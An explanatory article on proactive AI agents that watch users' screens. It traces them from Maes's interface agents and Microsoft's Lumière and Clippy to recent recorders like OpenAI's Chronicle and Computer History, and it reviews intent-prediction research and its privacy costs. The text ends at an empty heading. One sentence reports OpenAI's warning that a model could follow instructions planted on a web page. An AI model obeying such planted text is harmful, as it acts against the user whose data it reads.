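# Proactive agents that watch the screen: how they anticipate needs, how well they do it, and what they cost in privacy and control

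## What a proactive agent is and where the idea comes from

A proactive agent is software that observes what a person does on a computer or phone, infers what that person is trying to do, and offers help or acts without being told to. Most AI assistants have been reactive agents, which act only after the user tells them what to do. A very capable reactive agent may be able to open a restaurant's website, fill in the form and press the button, but it does so only after someone types a request such as "book a table for two at seven".

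Agents of either kind often work through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and text that a person sees and operates on a screen. Recent ones run on multimodal models, AI models that take images as well as text as input, so a screenshot can serve as their view of the computer. A trajectory is a time-ordered sequence of screenshots or interface events from one period of use. A proactive agent has to use the trajectory to extract an intent, which is the task the user is trying to do now or will want done next.

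*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test set for proactive agents, formally defines how they differ from reactive ones. A reactive agent draws each action *a* from a policy π(*a* | *s*, *I*, *H*), where *s* is the current screenshot, *I* the user's instruction and *H* the history of earlier screens and actions. Without *I* the policy has no goal, so a proactive agent has to supply *I* itself. It receives a trajectory *T* and a profile *U* of the user, and looks for the set of intents that maximises P(intents | *T*, *U*). The right answer is often the empty set, because real trajectories mix screens from several tasks with screens that belong to no task, such as idle scrolling.

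In an example adapted from Chai and colleagues, a user is chatting with a friend, who suggests dinner on Saturday at seven at a restaurant called Olmo. The user answers "sounds good" and goes back to a spreadsheet. An agent that has processed the chat could book a table, set a reminder, or stay silent. Booking saves the most work but does the most damage if it is wrong. The friend may already have reserved, a third person may be coming, or the user may have said "sounds good" only to be polite. A reminder risks little. Silence is best for a user who never forgets a dinner and hates pop-ups, but nothing on the screen shows whether that describes this user.

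The agent works in six steps. It records activity, here the chat and the return to the spreadsheet. It infers an intent, perhaps "book a table for two at Olmo, Saturday, 7 pm". It remembers what it has learned about the user from earlier activity, such as that this person always books by phone. It decides when to make an offer, either immediately, while the user is in the middle of a formula, or at the next break in the work. It decides how much to do, from making a suggestion to filling in a form to completing the booking. Finally, it learns from the user's response. A mistake in one step affects the steps after it, so an agent that infers the wrong Saturday will book the wrong evening even if it makes the offer at a good time.

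### Counting good and bad offers

Suppose that in one week a user has 15 real needs, moments when they would have welcomed help. An agent makes 10 offers, and the user wanted 6 of them. The agent's precision, the share of its offers that the user wanted, is 6/10. Its recall, the share of real needs that it caught, is 6/15. (Recall with a capital R is a Microsoft product.) The other 4 offers are false alarms, which are offers or actions that came when the user wanted none.

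An agent can easily score well on precision or recall if it scores badly on the other, so researchers combine the two in F1, their harmonic mean, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here are three invented agents facing the same 15 needs.

| Agent | Offers | Wanted | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
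| Timid | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Eager | 60 | 12 | 48 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The timid agent would rank first on an ordinary average, at 0.57, although it missed 13 of 15 needs. It ranks last on the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers.

F1 can be written as 2 × wanted ÷ (2 × wanted + false alarms + missed needs), so a false alarm lowers the score as much as a missed need. That may be fair for reminders, but it is hardly fair for restaurant bookings. F1 also can't be calculated for a stretch of use in which the user needs nothing, because recall then divides by zero. Chai and colleagues score these empty trajectories separately. They multiply the agent's average F1 by 1 ÷ (1 + ln(1 + *n*)), where *n* is the average number of intents the agent invents per empty trajectory. An agent that invents one intent per empty trajectory keeps 59% of its score.

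### Agents that looked over the user's shoulder

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory was building agents of this sort in the early 1990s. Her 1994 article *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload*, quoted in an Elon University collection of predictions, criticizes direct manipulation, the style of interface in which the user clicks and drags, because it obliges people "to initiate all tasks explicitly and to monitor all events". Maes thought untrained users would not cope with that for long. She proposed interface agents, programs that would work alongside the user as a personal assistant does. According to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes on the article, the two problems she faced were competence (how the agent learns when and how to help) and trust (how the user becomes comfortable delegating to it).

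Her answer to both was to let the agent start out ignorant and learn as it worked. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes two prototypes that worked this way, one for email and one for scheduling meetings. Each time the user did something, the agent stored the situation together with the action. For an email, the situation was a list of features such as the sender, the subject keywords and whether the user had replied. When a new message came in, the agent looked up the few stored situations most like it, predicted the action that scored best among them, and computed its confidence in that prediction. If the confidence was above a threshold called "tell-me", the agent suggested the action. If it was above a higher one, called "do-it", the agent took the action and reported it afterwards. The user set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, and could require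 more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse. In the dinner example, the user could set low thresholds for the reminder and high ones for the booking.

Maes and Kozierok say openly that the method requires the user's behaviour to be repetitive. Their agent could learn to file messages from a mailing list, but a first dinner at Olmo would give it very little to learn from.

The Lumière project, which Eric Horvitz and others began at Microsoft Research in 1993, aimed to help people who were stuck and so had no habit for an agent to copy. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a 1998 paper that went online in 2013, reports that the team first tested whether human experts could do the job. Subjects worked on tasks in the spreadsheet program Excel, believing that an experimental help system was tracking them. The "system" was an expert in another room who could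 see the subject's screen and type advice. The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes they recognized the goal only after a period of confusion. Bad advice misled both sides. Subjects took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned, which the expert took as confirmation of the wrong guess and followed with more advice based on it. With practice the experts grew more cautious and began to phrase advice as "if you are trying to do x, then...".

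The researchers collected the signs that experts relied on in these sessions, including searching through menus, pausing suddenly after activity, and immediately undoing an action. They put the signs into a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability for each possibility and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user would welcome help at 10% of moments, and that a pause after a menu search occurs at 60% of those moments but at only 10% of the others. Observing that pause raises the probability that help is welcome from 10% to 40%. The actual model also allowed for users who paused because something unrelated had distracted them, and it gave evidence less weight as it aged, in some cases with a half-life that experts set in numbers of user actions.

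The Excel prototype covered about 40 problems. It continuously estimated what the user needed help with and how likely the user was to want help at that moment. A small window appeared only when that likelihood passed a threshold, and it closed itself with a short apology if the user ignored it. *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, describes a slider on the window, running from "bother me less" to "bother me more", that let the user move the threshold. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* goes further into how to set such a threshold from the expected benefits and drawbacks.

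### What Microsoft shipped

The Office Assistant, a descendant of Lumière, reached the public in January 1997 as part of Office 97. It usually appeared as an animated paperclip named Clippit, better known as Clippy. It covered many more user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each Office program. But Horvitz and colleagues list several limitations. The assistant kept no lasting profile of the user and did not estimate the user's skill. It considered a few simple, recent actions instead of patterns over time, and when the user typed a question, it ignored what the user had just been doing. It also left out the prototype's estimate of whether help was welcome, and it showed the Bayesian results only when the user asked for them.

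Clippy popped up uninvited anyway. Horvitz explains that the Office team had put "a relatively simple rule-based system" on top of the Bayesian one to make the character appear with tips. He says the researchers had worried, when they heard about the plan, that it would distract people.

Steven Sinofsky, who helped lead the work on Office 97, gives the product team's account in Hardcore Software's _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_. He calls one rule in Word "the mistake". When someone started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name and pressed return, Word displayed a message that they seemed to be writing a letter. Clicking "Yes" launched a complicated wizard full of options that mostly went unused. The inference was sound, since a person who types "Dear Anna" is very probably writing a letter, but the message was still a false alarm for everyone who knew how to write one and didn't need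 help.

The two men disagree about what went wrong. Sinofsky says the AI "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions at any moment. He also recalls, with some pain, that the Microsoft researcher behind the Bayesian technology told *The Economist* that Office had used too little of it. Office 97 never ran Lumière's method of deciding when to step in, so we can only guess whether it would have annoyed fewer people. The letter rule's failure, at least, is evidence against the rules rather than the Bayesian model.

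Timing was only part of the complaint. The character also delivered Office's routine messages, such as the prompt to save a file, so even users who wanted no help had to deal with it. In the thesis *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, Luke Swartz found that people's responses depended on how the agent was labelled, what it looked like and whether it followed ordinary social etiquette. Sinofsky remembers that highly technical users were often hostile on sight and wanted to turn it off, while people in usability tests and focus groups praised it more often than anyone would now believe. Early praise for any assistant should therefore be treated with caution, since a short laboratory test does not show how users will feel after repeated interruptions.

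In *More about learning from the past*, a Microsoft blog post written some years later, Sinofsky concedes that the press "nearly universally panned" the assistant, though letters from people who loved it were still arriving. By then the company had given up on it. Microsoft (2001) announced that Office XP would ship with Clippy switched off, and a product manager called it "no longer necessary, or useful".

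### What multimodal models changed

These early agents could observe little of what the user did. Maes and Kozierok chose the features of an email by hand. Horvitz and colleagues needed a special version of Excel that reported its own events, and a purpose-built language to translate streams of clicks into meaningful actions such as "menu surfing". Both approaches required similar work for each new program. In the dinner example, the Lumière prototype would have detected activity in the spreadsheet but not in the chat.

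A multimodal model can read screenshots from any program directly. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), which Horvitz co-authored, describes a system that uses this ability to turn screenshots and other input into plain sentences about the user, each with a confidence score. From a wedding invitation on the screen, it might derive "User is invited to friend's wedding" with confidence 1.0, and "User needs to buy or rent a suit for the wedding" with 0.4, since nobody has said so. An assistant running on top of the system found Shaikh a place to rent a suit, within budget, without being asked. Unlike Lumière, which chose from a fixed list of problems, this system can infer any intent the model can put into a sentence, so no engineer had to plan for weddings.

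The old limit on what an agent can notice has largely gone, but the problem that sank Clippy remains and may be worse, because an agent that can process every chat and document will find far more occasions to interrupt. In *Profoundly Proactive*, an October commentary on the new assistants Muse, Dots and Instinct, Siegler (2026) sees their unprompted nudges as the key to their appeal, but warns that too many nudges, or "creepy" ones, will drive people to switch them off. These assistants depend on users connecting their email and calendars.

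OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a broader assistant, a version of ChatGPT that continuously monitors the user's screen, meetings and calls. In an interview with the investor Cory Levy, which IANS's *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026) reported on August 19, he said it could arrive within six months, which would mean by February 2027. OpenAI already has an opt-in feature, Computer History, that logs activity on a Mac. The assistant Altman pictured "watches every meeting you're in, records every call". As a user wrote a sales email, it would suggest improvements based on past conversations with that customer. Users would choose which sources to connect, such as text messages, email, documents and Slack workplace chats, and the assistant would carry out tasks only with their authorisation. Altman, who has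 a commercial interest in the product, said it was "only one model generation away" from being "incredibly useful".

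## Recording what the user does

A proactive agent can record activity in two main ways. It can take screenshots and pass them to a multimodal model, or it can log events, such as clicks, typing, switches between apps, and the text that programs make available to the operating system. OpenAI released Chronicle, which took screenshots, in April 2026 and replaced it in August with Computer History, which logs events.

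### Screenshots and event streams

A screenshot contains whatever the user could see at one moment, in any program, whether or not the program's developers planned for it. If the friend in the dinner example had sent a photo of a poster with Olmo's opening hours, a screenshot of the chat would include the hours, as well as a bank balance visible in the next window. But screenshots show little of what the user did. Two screenshots of a spreadsheet may show that a total rose from 410 to 460, but not whether the user typed a new number, pasted one or pressed undo. They also leave out text that has scrolled out of view.

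On a Mac, an event log uses the accessibility interface, the part of the operating system that passes window contents to tools such as screen readers for blind people. According to 9to5Mac, the events Computer History gets from it include clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and app switches. The log therefore shows the order of the user's actions, which screenshots mostly don't. It also receives text as characters, so a model can't misread a blurry 7 as a 1.

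Kaspersky's *Dear diary*, a guide to Computer History from a company that sells security software, describes what such a log records and what it omits. The log includes window titles, blocks of text, the captions of images on web pages, and text as the user types it. For a video, it records the title and description but not the picture. For a folder of photos, it records only the file and folder names, so a photo of the poster for Olmo might appear as "IMG_2041", which wouldn't help an agent book a table. For a video call, it records only the title of the meeting window, unless live captions are on. It omits password fields that show dots.

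The quality of the log also depends on each program's developers. A program that draws its own window contents, as many games do, may expose little more than a title through the accessibility interface. For ordinary office programs and web pages, though, the interface saves most of the work that went into Lumière's special version of Excel.

Events usually take less computation to process than screenshots. Models break their input into small units called tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screenshot takes 1,500 tokens and an event takes 100. Over an eight-hour day, one screenshot per second would take about 43 million tokens, and one every ten seconds would take 4.3 million. Kaspersky cites tests by digital forensics researchers in which two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 events. At that rate, eight hours would produce 14,000 events, or 1.4 million tokens, which is about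 a thirtieth of the total for screenshots every second and a third of the total for screenshots every ten seconds.

Chronicle used background agents to turn screenshots into memories, and their work counted towards the limit on how much a subscriber could ask for. *Chronicle*, OpenAI's guide to the feature, warned that these agents "consume rate limits quickly". A user could assign a different model to the job.

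Recorders can also combine the two methods. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes Appshots, a feature that lets the user attach the front window to a chat by pressing both Command keys. ChatGPT then receives a screenshot and any text the app makes available. Appshots captures only what the user chooses to share, but it is no use to an agent that has to notice things unasked. Screenpipe, an open-source recorder, continuously records screen images, text and sound. It stores them in a database on the user's machine, where other software can search them.

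### When to capture and which frames to keep

The simplest recorder takes a screenshot on a timer, as Microsoft's Recall does every few seconds. A longer interval leaves fewer screenshots to store and process, but the recorder misses more of what appears on the screen. If it captures every *T* seconds and a notification stays on the screen for *d* seconds, with *d* shorter than *T*, the chance of capturing the notification is *d*/*T*. With a 30-second timer, a five-second notification has a one in six chance of being recorded.

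A recorder can instead capture the screen only when the user does something, such as clicking or switching windows. This avoids hundreds of identical pictures of an idle screen, but it misses changes that the user didn't cause. For example, the friend's message about Olmo could arrive while the user is reading. A recorder that captures on input and also on a slow timer would cover both cases, but it would also store some duplicates.

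Most recorders that use screenshots will have to discard duplicates, because consecutive screens are often nearly identical. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) introduces Coco, a proactive desktop agent with a precise rule for doing this. Coco first matches the user's mouse and keyboard actions to the screenshots. It then keeps the first and last frames of each batch, plus any frame in between that differs enough from the last one it kept. Coco's observing model can run on a single consumer machine, so raw screen content need not leave that machine.

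The measure of difference is the mean squared error between the two images:

MSE = (1/*n*) × Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the colour values of the two frames, and *n* is the number of values, three for each pixel. Coco keeps the frame if the error is above a threshold τ. When it discards a frame, it attaches that frame's actions to the next frame it keeps. So the model might receive one picture of a finished sentence along with all the typing that produced it.

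Coco compares each new frame with the last frame it kept, rather than the previous frame, so small changes add up. Suppose a screen has 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, with colour values from 0 to 255, and each letter the user types turns 50 white pixels black. One letter then produces an error of about 1.6. If τ were 50, Coco would keep a new frame after about 32 letters, whereas a recorder that compared each frame with the one before it could discard a whole page of typing.

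The rule's weakness is that it measures how much of the picture changed, regardless of what the change meant. Suppose the friend edits the message to move dinner from 7 to 8, turning 200 pixels from white to black. The error is about 6. An animated advert of 300 × 250 pixels, with every colour value shifting by 50, produces an error of about 90. With τ at 50, Coco would keep a frame for the advert and drop the one with the new dinner time. Coco always keeps the last frame of a batch, so the model would still receive the new time if it stayed on the screen until then. A recorder that also compared the text from the accessibility interface would detect the edit at once.

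Discarding near-duplicate frames reduces processing and also frees space in the key–value cache, where a model stores intermediate results for each token. The model can reuse these results if a later request begins with the same tokens. Two screenshots that look identical to a person can produce different tokens if a few pixels differ, so near-duplicates fill the cache and push out results that the model could have reused. When Shao and colleagues replayed a workload on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA desktop computer, frame selection raised the cache hit rate from 26.7% to 45.2%.

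This is good evidence that frame selection makes better use of a small machine's memory. But the hit rate can't show whether the discarded frames contained anything the agent needed. To test that, researchers would have to compare the agent's offers with and without the rule over the same activity.

Coco also schedules its work to protect the cache. It prioritizes observing the screen and answering the user, and waits for idle periods to adapt to the user, starting the lightest jobs after one minute of inactivity. Consecutive observing requests begin with the same instructions, so the stored results for those instructions can stay in the cache.

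### Turning captures into text

Even a well-filtered set of screenshots is too bulky to keep in a model's context for long, so agents turn the screenshots into text. One method is optical character recognition (OCR), which extracts the characters in an image. It takes little compute but loses most of the layout. In the dinner chat, the position of each message shows who wrote it, so a plain list of the words might not show whether the friend or the user proposed Saturday. Another method is to use a multimodal model, which can use the layout to write a sentence such as "The user agreed to a friend's suggestion of dinner at Olmo". Chronicle used both methods, giving a model selected frames as well as their OCR text.

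Coco's observing model writes a short note on what is new in the recent activity, a guess at the user's immediate goal, and a reason for offering help or staying silent, followed by its decision. Coco stores the notes and gives the model the latest ones as context for the next observation. Writing the notes also seems to improve the decision. Shao and colleagues tested a version that output only the decision, using three models and two methods of adapting each model to a user. F1 fell in five of the six combinations, in one case from 0.48 to 0.30, and rose very slightly in the sixth. This version left out both the note and the guess at the goal, so the test can't show how much each contributes.

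Computer History produced a summary every ten minutes in MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, whereas Coco works on windows of several seconds. One summary, quoted in part in the review, was nearly 700 words long. If every summary were that long, an eight-hour day would produce 48 of them, or more than 30,000 words. An agent that relied only on these summaries could also offer help ten minutes late. That delay would be fine for planning a Saturday dinner, but it would make the help useless to someone stuck on a formula.

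If a model wrongly writes "dinner on Sunday" and the recorder then deletes the screenshot, neither the agent nor the user can go back to check. The MacStories file takes the sensible precaution of marking what is uncertain. It records that the reviewer had queued an image for upload, but that "no completed upload" was observed. It also describes a visit to the settings page as "likely related" to the article. If a later step drops the word "likely", that guess will be treated as a fact about the user.

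OpenAI says that when a file, Slack thread or dashboard was a better source than the screen, its coding agent, Codex, used Chronicle to identify that source and then read it directly. This is a good use for an imperfect record, because the record only has to be accurate enough to find the right document.

### Chronicle and Computer History

OpenAI calls Computer History "a rebuilt system rather than a rename". The details in the table come mainly from the company's guide to Chronicle, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), and Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*, which quotes the guide to Computer History. Chronicle's launch date comes from Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* (2026).

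| | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | April 20, 2026, as a research preview | August 13, 2026 |
| What it captures | Screenshots | Clicks, typing, shortcuts, app switches, and text from the accessibility interface |
| What it leaves out | Microphone and system audio | Screenshots, screen recordings, all audio, private browsing |
| What goes to OpenAI's servers | Selected screenshots, OCR text, timing information, local file paths | Event files, for summarizing |
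| Life of raw data on the Mac | 6 hours | 48 hours |
| Form of the memories | Unencrypted Markdown (plain text) files on the Mac | The same |
| User's settings | Off by default; pause button; memory files open to editing and deletion | Off by default; pause button; lists of apps and sites; deletion by entry or by period |
| Availability | Pro subscribers on macOS, outside the EU, UK and Switzerland | Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers on macOS; at first outside the European Economic Area (EEA), UK and Switzerland |

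OpenAI promised to delete screenshots older than six hours "while Chronicle is running", so images may have stayed longer on the Mac of someone who switched it off. For Computer History, Kaspersky says the raw data disappears once the summary is ready, while Help Net Security reports deletion after 48 hours. The longer period is the safer assumption. At the event rate in the forensic tests, two eight-hour working days would leave about 28,000 events on the machine.

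Both features store data on the Mac but process it on OpenAI's servers, where a temporary session turns the raw data into memories and sends them back to the user's computer. OpenAI says it does not keep the raw data afterwards unless the law requires it. The memories are sent again whenever ChatGPT or Codex uses them to answer a request. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* explains that OpenAI does not train models on Computer History's memory files themselves, but may train on a chat that includes their contents, depending on the user's settings. Much the same rule applied to Chronicle's memories.

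The settings have improved more clearly. Chronicle's guide told users to pause it before they opened anything sensitive, so they were protected only if they remembered every time. Computer History lets users list apps and websites in advance and either exclude them or record only those. Recording only listed ones is safer, because a newly installed app stays out until the user adds it. Users can also clear the last ten minutes, hour or day, or the whole history. In a company, an administrator has to allow the feature first, and each employee then chooses whether to opt in.

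These settings still depend heavily on the user. The MacStories reviewer began by excluding three password apps. When he turned the feature on, he had also agreed to pause it during audio and video calls, which he doubted many people would bother to do.

On August 20, a week after launching Computer History, OpenAI opened it to Pro users in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) announced the same for Business users. Articles from launch week that describe the feature as unavailable in Europe are out of date. The general release notes up to September 10 list no other change to it. It still requires a Mac and one of the more expensive plans.

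On its own, neither recorder makes ChatGPT a proactive agent. Most of the uses OpenAI describes begin with a request, such as "Find the planning document I was working on yesterday". In the launch announcement, reproduced in Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*, OpenAI also promises that ChatGPT will "suggest skills and automations" based on how people use their computers. The assistant Altman described in August would need a broader record, because he wants it to cover calls and Computer History doesn't record sound.

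### Whether events expose less

The switch to events reduces the number of images OpenAI receives. A Chronicle screenshot could include a family photo, a scanned passport or a frame from a video call, whereas Computer History would record only a file name or window title, plus any caption or other text describing the image. Computer History also does not need macOS's screen recording permission, as IT Brief New Zealand notes, so the user no longer has to give the app access to everything on the display.

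For text, the gain is much less certain. An email or chat message is as readable through the accessibility interface as it is in a screenshot. Recording typing as events may even expose more than screenshots did. Suppose the user in the dinner example first types "honestly, I'd rather stay in", deletes it, and sends "sounds good". A screenshot would include the deleted words only if it was taken during those few seconds, but a log of text as the user types could contain them all. Those words would help an agent decide whether to book a table, but the user decided not to share them with anyone.

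The summaries, which are the lasting part of the record, have changed least. Chronicle and Computer History both produce them as plain text that OpenAI does not encrypt. OpenAI warns that, with either one, other programs could read the files and a model could follow instructions planted on a web page. The MacStories file names a colleague the reviewer exchanged messages with, although the conversation was brief and the file contains no image. A summary written from screenshots could have included the same name.

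So Computer History is better for users who worry mainly about photos, video or scanned documents. The change in capture method does little to protect private conversations, and the new setting that excludes whole apps from the record helps more. If the reviewer had excluded Messages as well as his password apps, his colleague's name would probably not have been in the file.

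## Working out what the user wants

Once an agent has a record of the user's activity, it has to infer the user's intent from it. Researchers study three versions of this problem: naming the task in progress, such as "agreeing to dinner with a friend"; predicting the user's next action, such as "goes back to the spreadsheet"; and predicting a future need that the user has not begun to act on, such as "book a table for two at Olmo".

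An agent that is good at one of these may be poor at the others. Predicting that the user will return to the spreadsheet would be right but useless, because the user can switch windows without help. If the agent predicted the booking, it could save the user some trouble. But the user might not think about a table until Friday, so you couldn't tell from the next few hours of the record whether the prediction was right.

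### One trajectory, several intents

Suppose the user, after answering "sounds good", opens the calendar and looks at Saturday. The user may be checking that the evening is free, getting ready to add the dinner, or looking for an excuse to cancel. Or the user may have remembered an unrelated dentist's appointment that morning. The screenshots would be the same in all four cases, but an offer to book a table would be premature in the first, welcome in the second, awkward in the third and irrelevant in the fourth.

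People can't always resolve this kind of ambiguity either. *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks a flight, perhaps for its price or its departure time. It cites earlier research in which people wrote down the intent behind recorded trajectories. The written intents matched in only 80% of cases on the web and 76% on phones, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit for models. That limit applies to an observer who sees only the trajectory. An agent that knew this user always takes the cheapest flight could do better.

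Some intents leave no trace in a recording. One task in the phone recordings was to delete every email from a particular sender, who had sent none. Nobody could tell from such a recording that the person had meant to delete anything.

### Naming the task in progress

Cohen and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, wanted to infer a user's intent with models small enough to run on a phone. Small models struggled when given a whole trajectory at once, so the team split the work between a model that summarises and a model that infers the intent.

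The summarising model handles one interaction at a time, meaning a screenshot and the user's action on it. It also receives the interactions just before and after, because the next screen often shows what a click achieved. It fills in three fields: the important details on the screen, the user's action, and any speculation about the user's purpose. The program then deletes the speculation. For the calendar, it might keep "calendar open at Saturday" and "tapped the 7 pm slot" but discard "wants to cancel dinner". The team added the third field because small models tended to include speculation anyway, and it is easy to remove from a separate field.

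The inferring model receives all the summaries in order and writes a short statement of the overall intent. The researchers fine-tuned this model, training it further on examples of the task. Their early attempts taught it to make things up. If the correct answer mentioned a Friday flight but the summaries had left out the day, the model learned to add plausible details of its own. The team fixed this by having a large model remove from each training answer anything the summaries didn't support.

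To score the results, the team broke each intent into separate facts, such as "book a flight" and "the flight is on Friday", and calculated precision and recall over them. On Mind2Web, a collection of website tasks, the small model Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B reached an F1 of 0.752 with the split method and 0.659 when prompted to reason through the whole trajectory in one go. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730 with the same kind of prompt. On AndroidControl, a collection of phone tasks, the split method and the large model scored almost the same, 0.630 and 0.634. The models are old now, but the result is still useful to anyone who wants to keep screenshots on the user's own device.

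Removing the neighbouring screens lowered F1 from 0.752 to 0.711, the largest drop from any change the team tried. This is a problem for a live agent, which has no next screen yet when it processes the latest one. The team suggests giving the last screenshot directly to the model that infers what the user wants, which also saves time. The method costs two to three times as much as a single call to the small model, but Gemini 1.5 Pro cost more than 30 times as much per token as the small model.

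The summaries also lost 16% of the true facts, and the inferring model then dropped 18% of those that remained. In the dinner example, the missing fact could be the day, the time or the name of the restaurant, and an agent needs all three to book a table.

These tests were also easier than real use. Each trajectory contained a single task, which in Mind2Web took place on a single website, and the person doing it was following an instruction. The record is much messier when someone stops partway through working on a spreadsheet to arrange dinner.

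### Predicting what comes next

Next actions are convenient to study because what the user does next soon shows whether a prediction was right. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) used this to train a model called LongNAP on real phone use. They took a month of screenshots from 20 people, covering about 1,800 hours of use in 2021, and had a multimodal model turn them into 360,000 short descriptions of actions, each covering about 15 seconds. LongNAP receives the last 16 descriptions and predicts the next 8, which cover roughly the next two minutes.

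In one example, a researcher has just read the reviews of a paper. LongNAP first makes a quick prediction that the researcher may revise the paper, and uses it to search a memory of its earlier reasoning about the same person. The search finds notes that this person divides work among coauthors and prefers Slack. LongNAP revises its prediction to include these habits: the researcher will look through the experiment results, open Slack and message the coauthors about what remains to be done.

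During training, LongNAP produces four such predictions at a time. A judge model compares them with what the person did next and gives each a score from 0 to 1. The training makes high-scoring reasoning more likely, and the best reasoning of the four goes into the memory.

The team trained a separate copy of LongNAP for each person on two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. LongNAP averaged 0.38, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash prompted with relevant examples from the person's past, and 0.21 for a copy of LongNAP's base model trained only to imitate past actions. The judge model had also supplied the scores for training, so LongNAP might have learned to get high scores from that judge without making better predictions. Two of the researchers therefore compared predictions by hand, and preferred LongNAP's in 79% of its comparisons with other methods.

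A score of 0.5 means roughly that the prediction had the right actions but differed in details or order. LongNAP reached that score in 17.1% of cases. Its confidence was measured by how closely 20 sampled predictions agreed. In the most confident tenth of cases, the share reaching 0.5 rose to only 26%.

LongNAP depends heavily on data from the individual user. When the team trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others, its lead over Gemini shrank from 39% to 13%. Some people are much easier to predict than others. One participant used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys, and LongNAP scored 0.46 for that person, compared with 0.30 for the least predictable participant. Maes and Kozierok's 1993 agents needed users who behaved repetitively, and repetition still makes prediction much easier.

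Even a perfect predictor of actions would not necessarily be helpful. Shaikh and colleagues point out that a habitual procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. Their experimental assistant, SleepWalk, passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent that carries them out. If LongNAP predicted that a procrastinator was about to visit a video site, SleepWalk might open it for them.

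*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) predicts whole tasks on phones, such as ordering a coffee, instead of actions lasting a few seconds. Whenever one of the 90 participants switched apps, a dialog box asked what they wanted to do, so the labels come from the users themselves, which is an unusual strength. The full dataset contains 72,511 intents and more than 700,000 actions across 52 apps, but only 13,149 of the intents came from real people. Language models generated the rest from profiles of real or imaginary users, and an agent acted them out on simulated phones. The team used only real data for testing.

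The system first divides the stream of actions into tasks and names each one. After fine-tuning, two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B, divided the stream perfectly. The best model without fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 69%. However, the recorder started a new task at every switch of app, and the descriptions given to the models name the app, so a model could probably do very well just by detecting when the name changed. If the user arranged dinner and then a lift to the airport in the same chat, the recorder would treat both as one task.

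The system predicts the next task from up to 50 earlier tasks, the time and a profile of the user. The best model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, picked the right one of about 120 task categories in 54.2% of cases. For ten people whose data it had not trained on, its accuracy fell to 43.6%. Without fine-tuning, Qwen-max reached 48.5% and GPT-4o 34.5%. With the raw list of actions instead of named tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 12% and the fine-tuned Qwen model's fell from 50% to 8.5%. This supports the approach of Cohen and colleagues, who also turn low-level activity into short text before inferring anything larger.

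An agent then tried to carry out the predicted tasks. It completed 22.7% of them, compared with 47.6% when it was given the user's real intent. Wrong predictions therefore cut its success rate by about half, but even with the real intent it failed at more than half the tasks.

The team also tried withholding predictions that scored low on a separate confidence check. Without this filter, the agent would attempt all 100 of 100 predictions and complete about 23. With a confidence threshold of 0.6, it would attempt 40 and complete about 12, and with a threshold of 0.8, it would attempt 14 and complete about 5. Failures fall from about 77 to 28 and then to 9, but at the higher threshold the agent also gives up most of its useful work, which a user who strongly dislikes failures might accept.

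Act2Intention shows its suggestion whenever the phone wakes up. Unlike ProAgentBench, another recent benchmark, it does not test whether that is the right moment. It also includes no feedback from real users on whether the suggestions were useful. A correct prediction that someone is about to open a messaging app would score well, although few people need help with that.

### Keeping a list of open intents

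The screens that reveal a future need, such as the table at Olmo, may be scattered among others. Chai and colleagues, who created PIRA-Bench, also built a framework called PIRF to help general multimodal models handle this. At each new screenshot, PIRF gives the model the ten most recent frames, a profile of the user and a list of open intents. The model then creates a new intent, resumes an earlier one, updates the current one, or stays idle if the screen is unrelated to any task. It also checks whether the user has finished, changed or abandoned anything on the list, and deletes intents that no longer apply.

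Here is how PIRF might handle a longer version of the dinner example.

| On the screen | Step | Open intents afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet with an unfinished formula | Create | Finish the budget |
| The friend's message about Olmo | Create | Finish the budget; have dinner at Olmo |
| The user's reply, "sounds good" | Update | Finish the budget; book a table for two at Olmo, Saturday, 7 pm |
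| News headlines scrolling past | Idle | No change |
| The spreadsheet again | Resume | No change |
| A message from the friend: "I've booked us a table" | Resume, then delete | Finish the budget |

The list keeps a record of the dinner after the chat has dropped out of the last ten frames. It also lets the agent withdraw an outdated suggestion. But PIRF can delete an intent only if something on the screen shows that it no longer applies. If the friend books the table and tells the user in person, the booking stays on the list. The idle step can also fail. If one of the headlines is about a new restaurant, the model may create an intent to eat there.

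### PIRA-Bench

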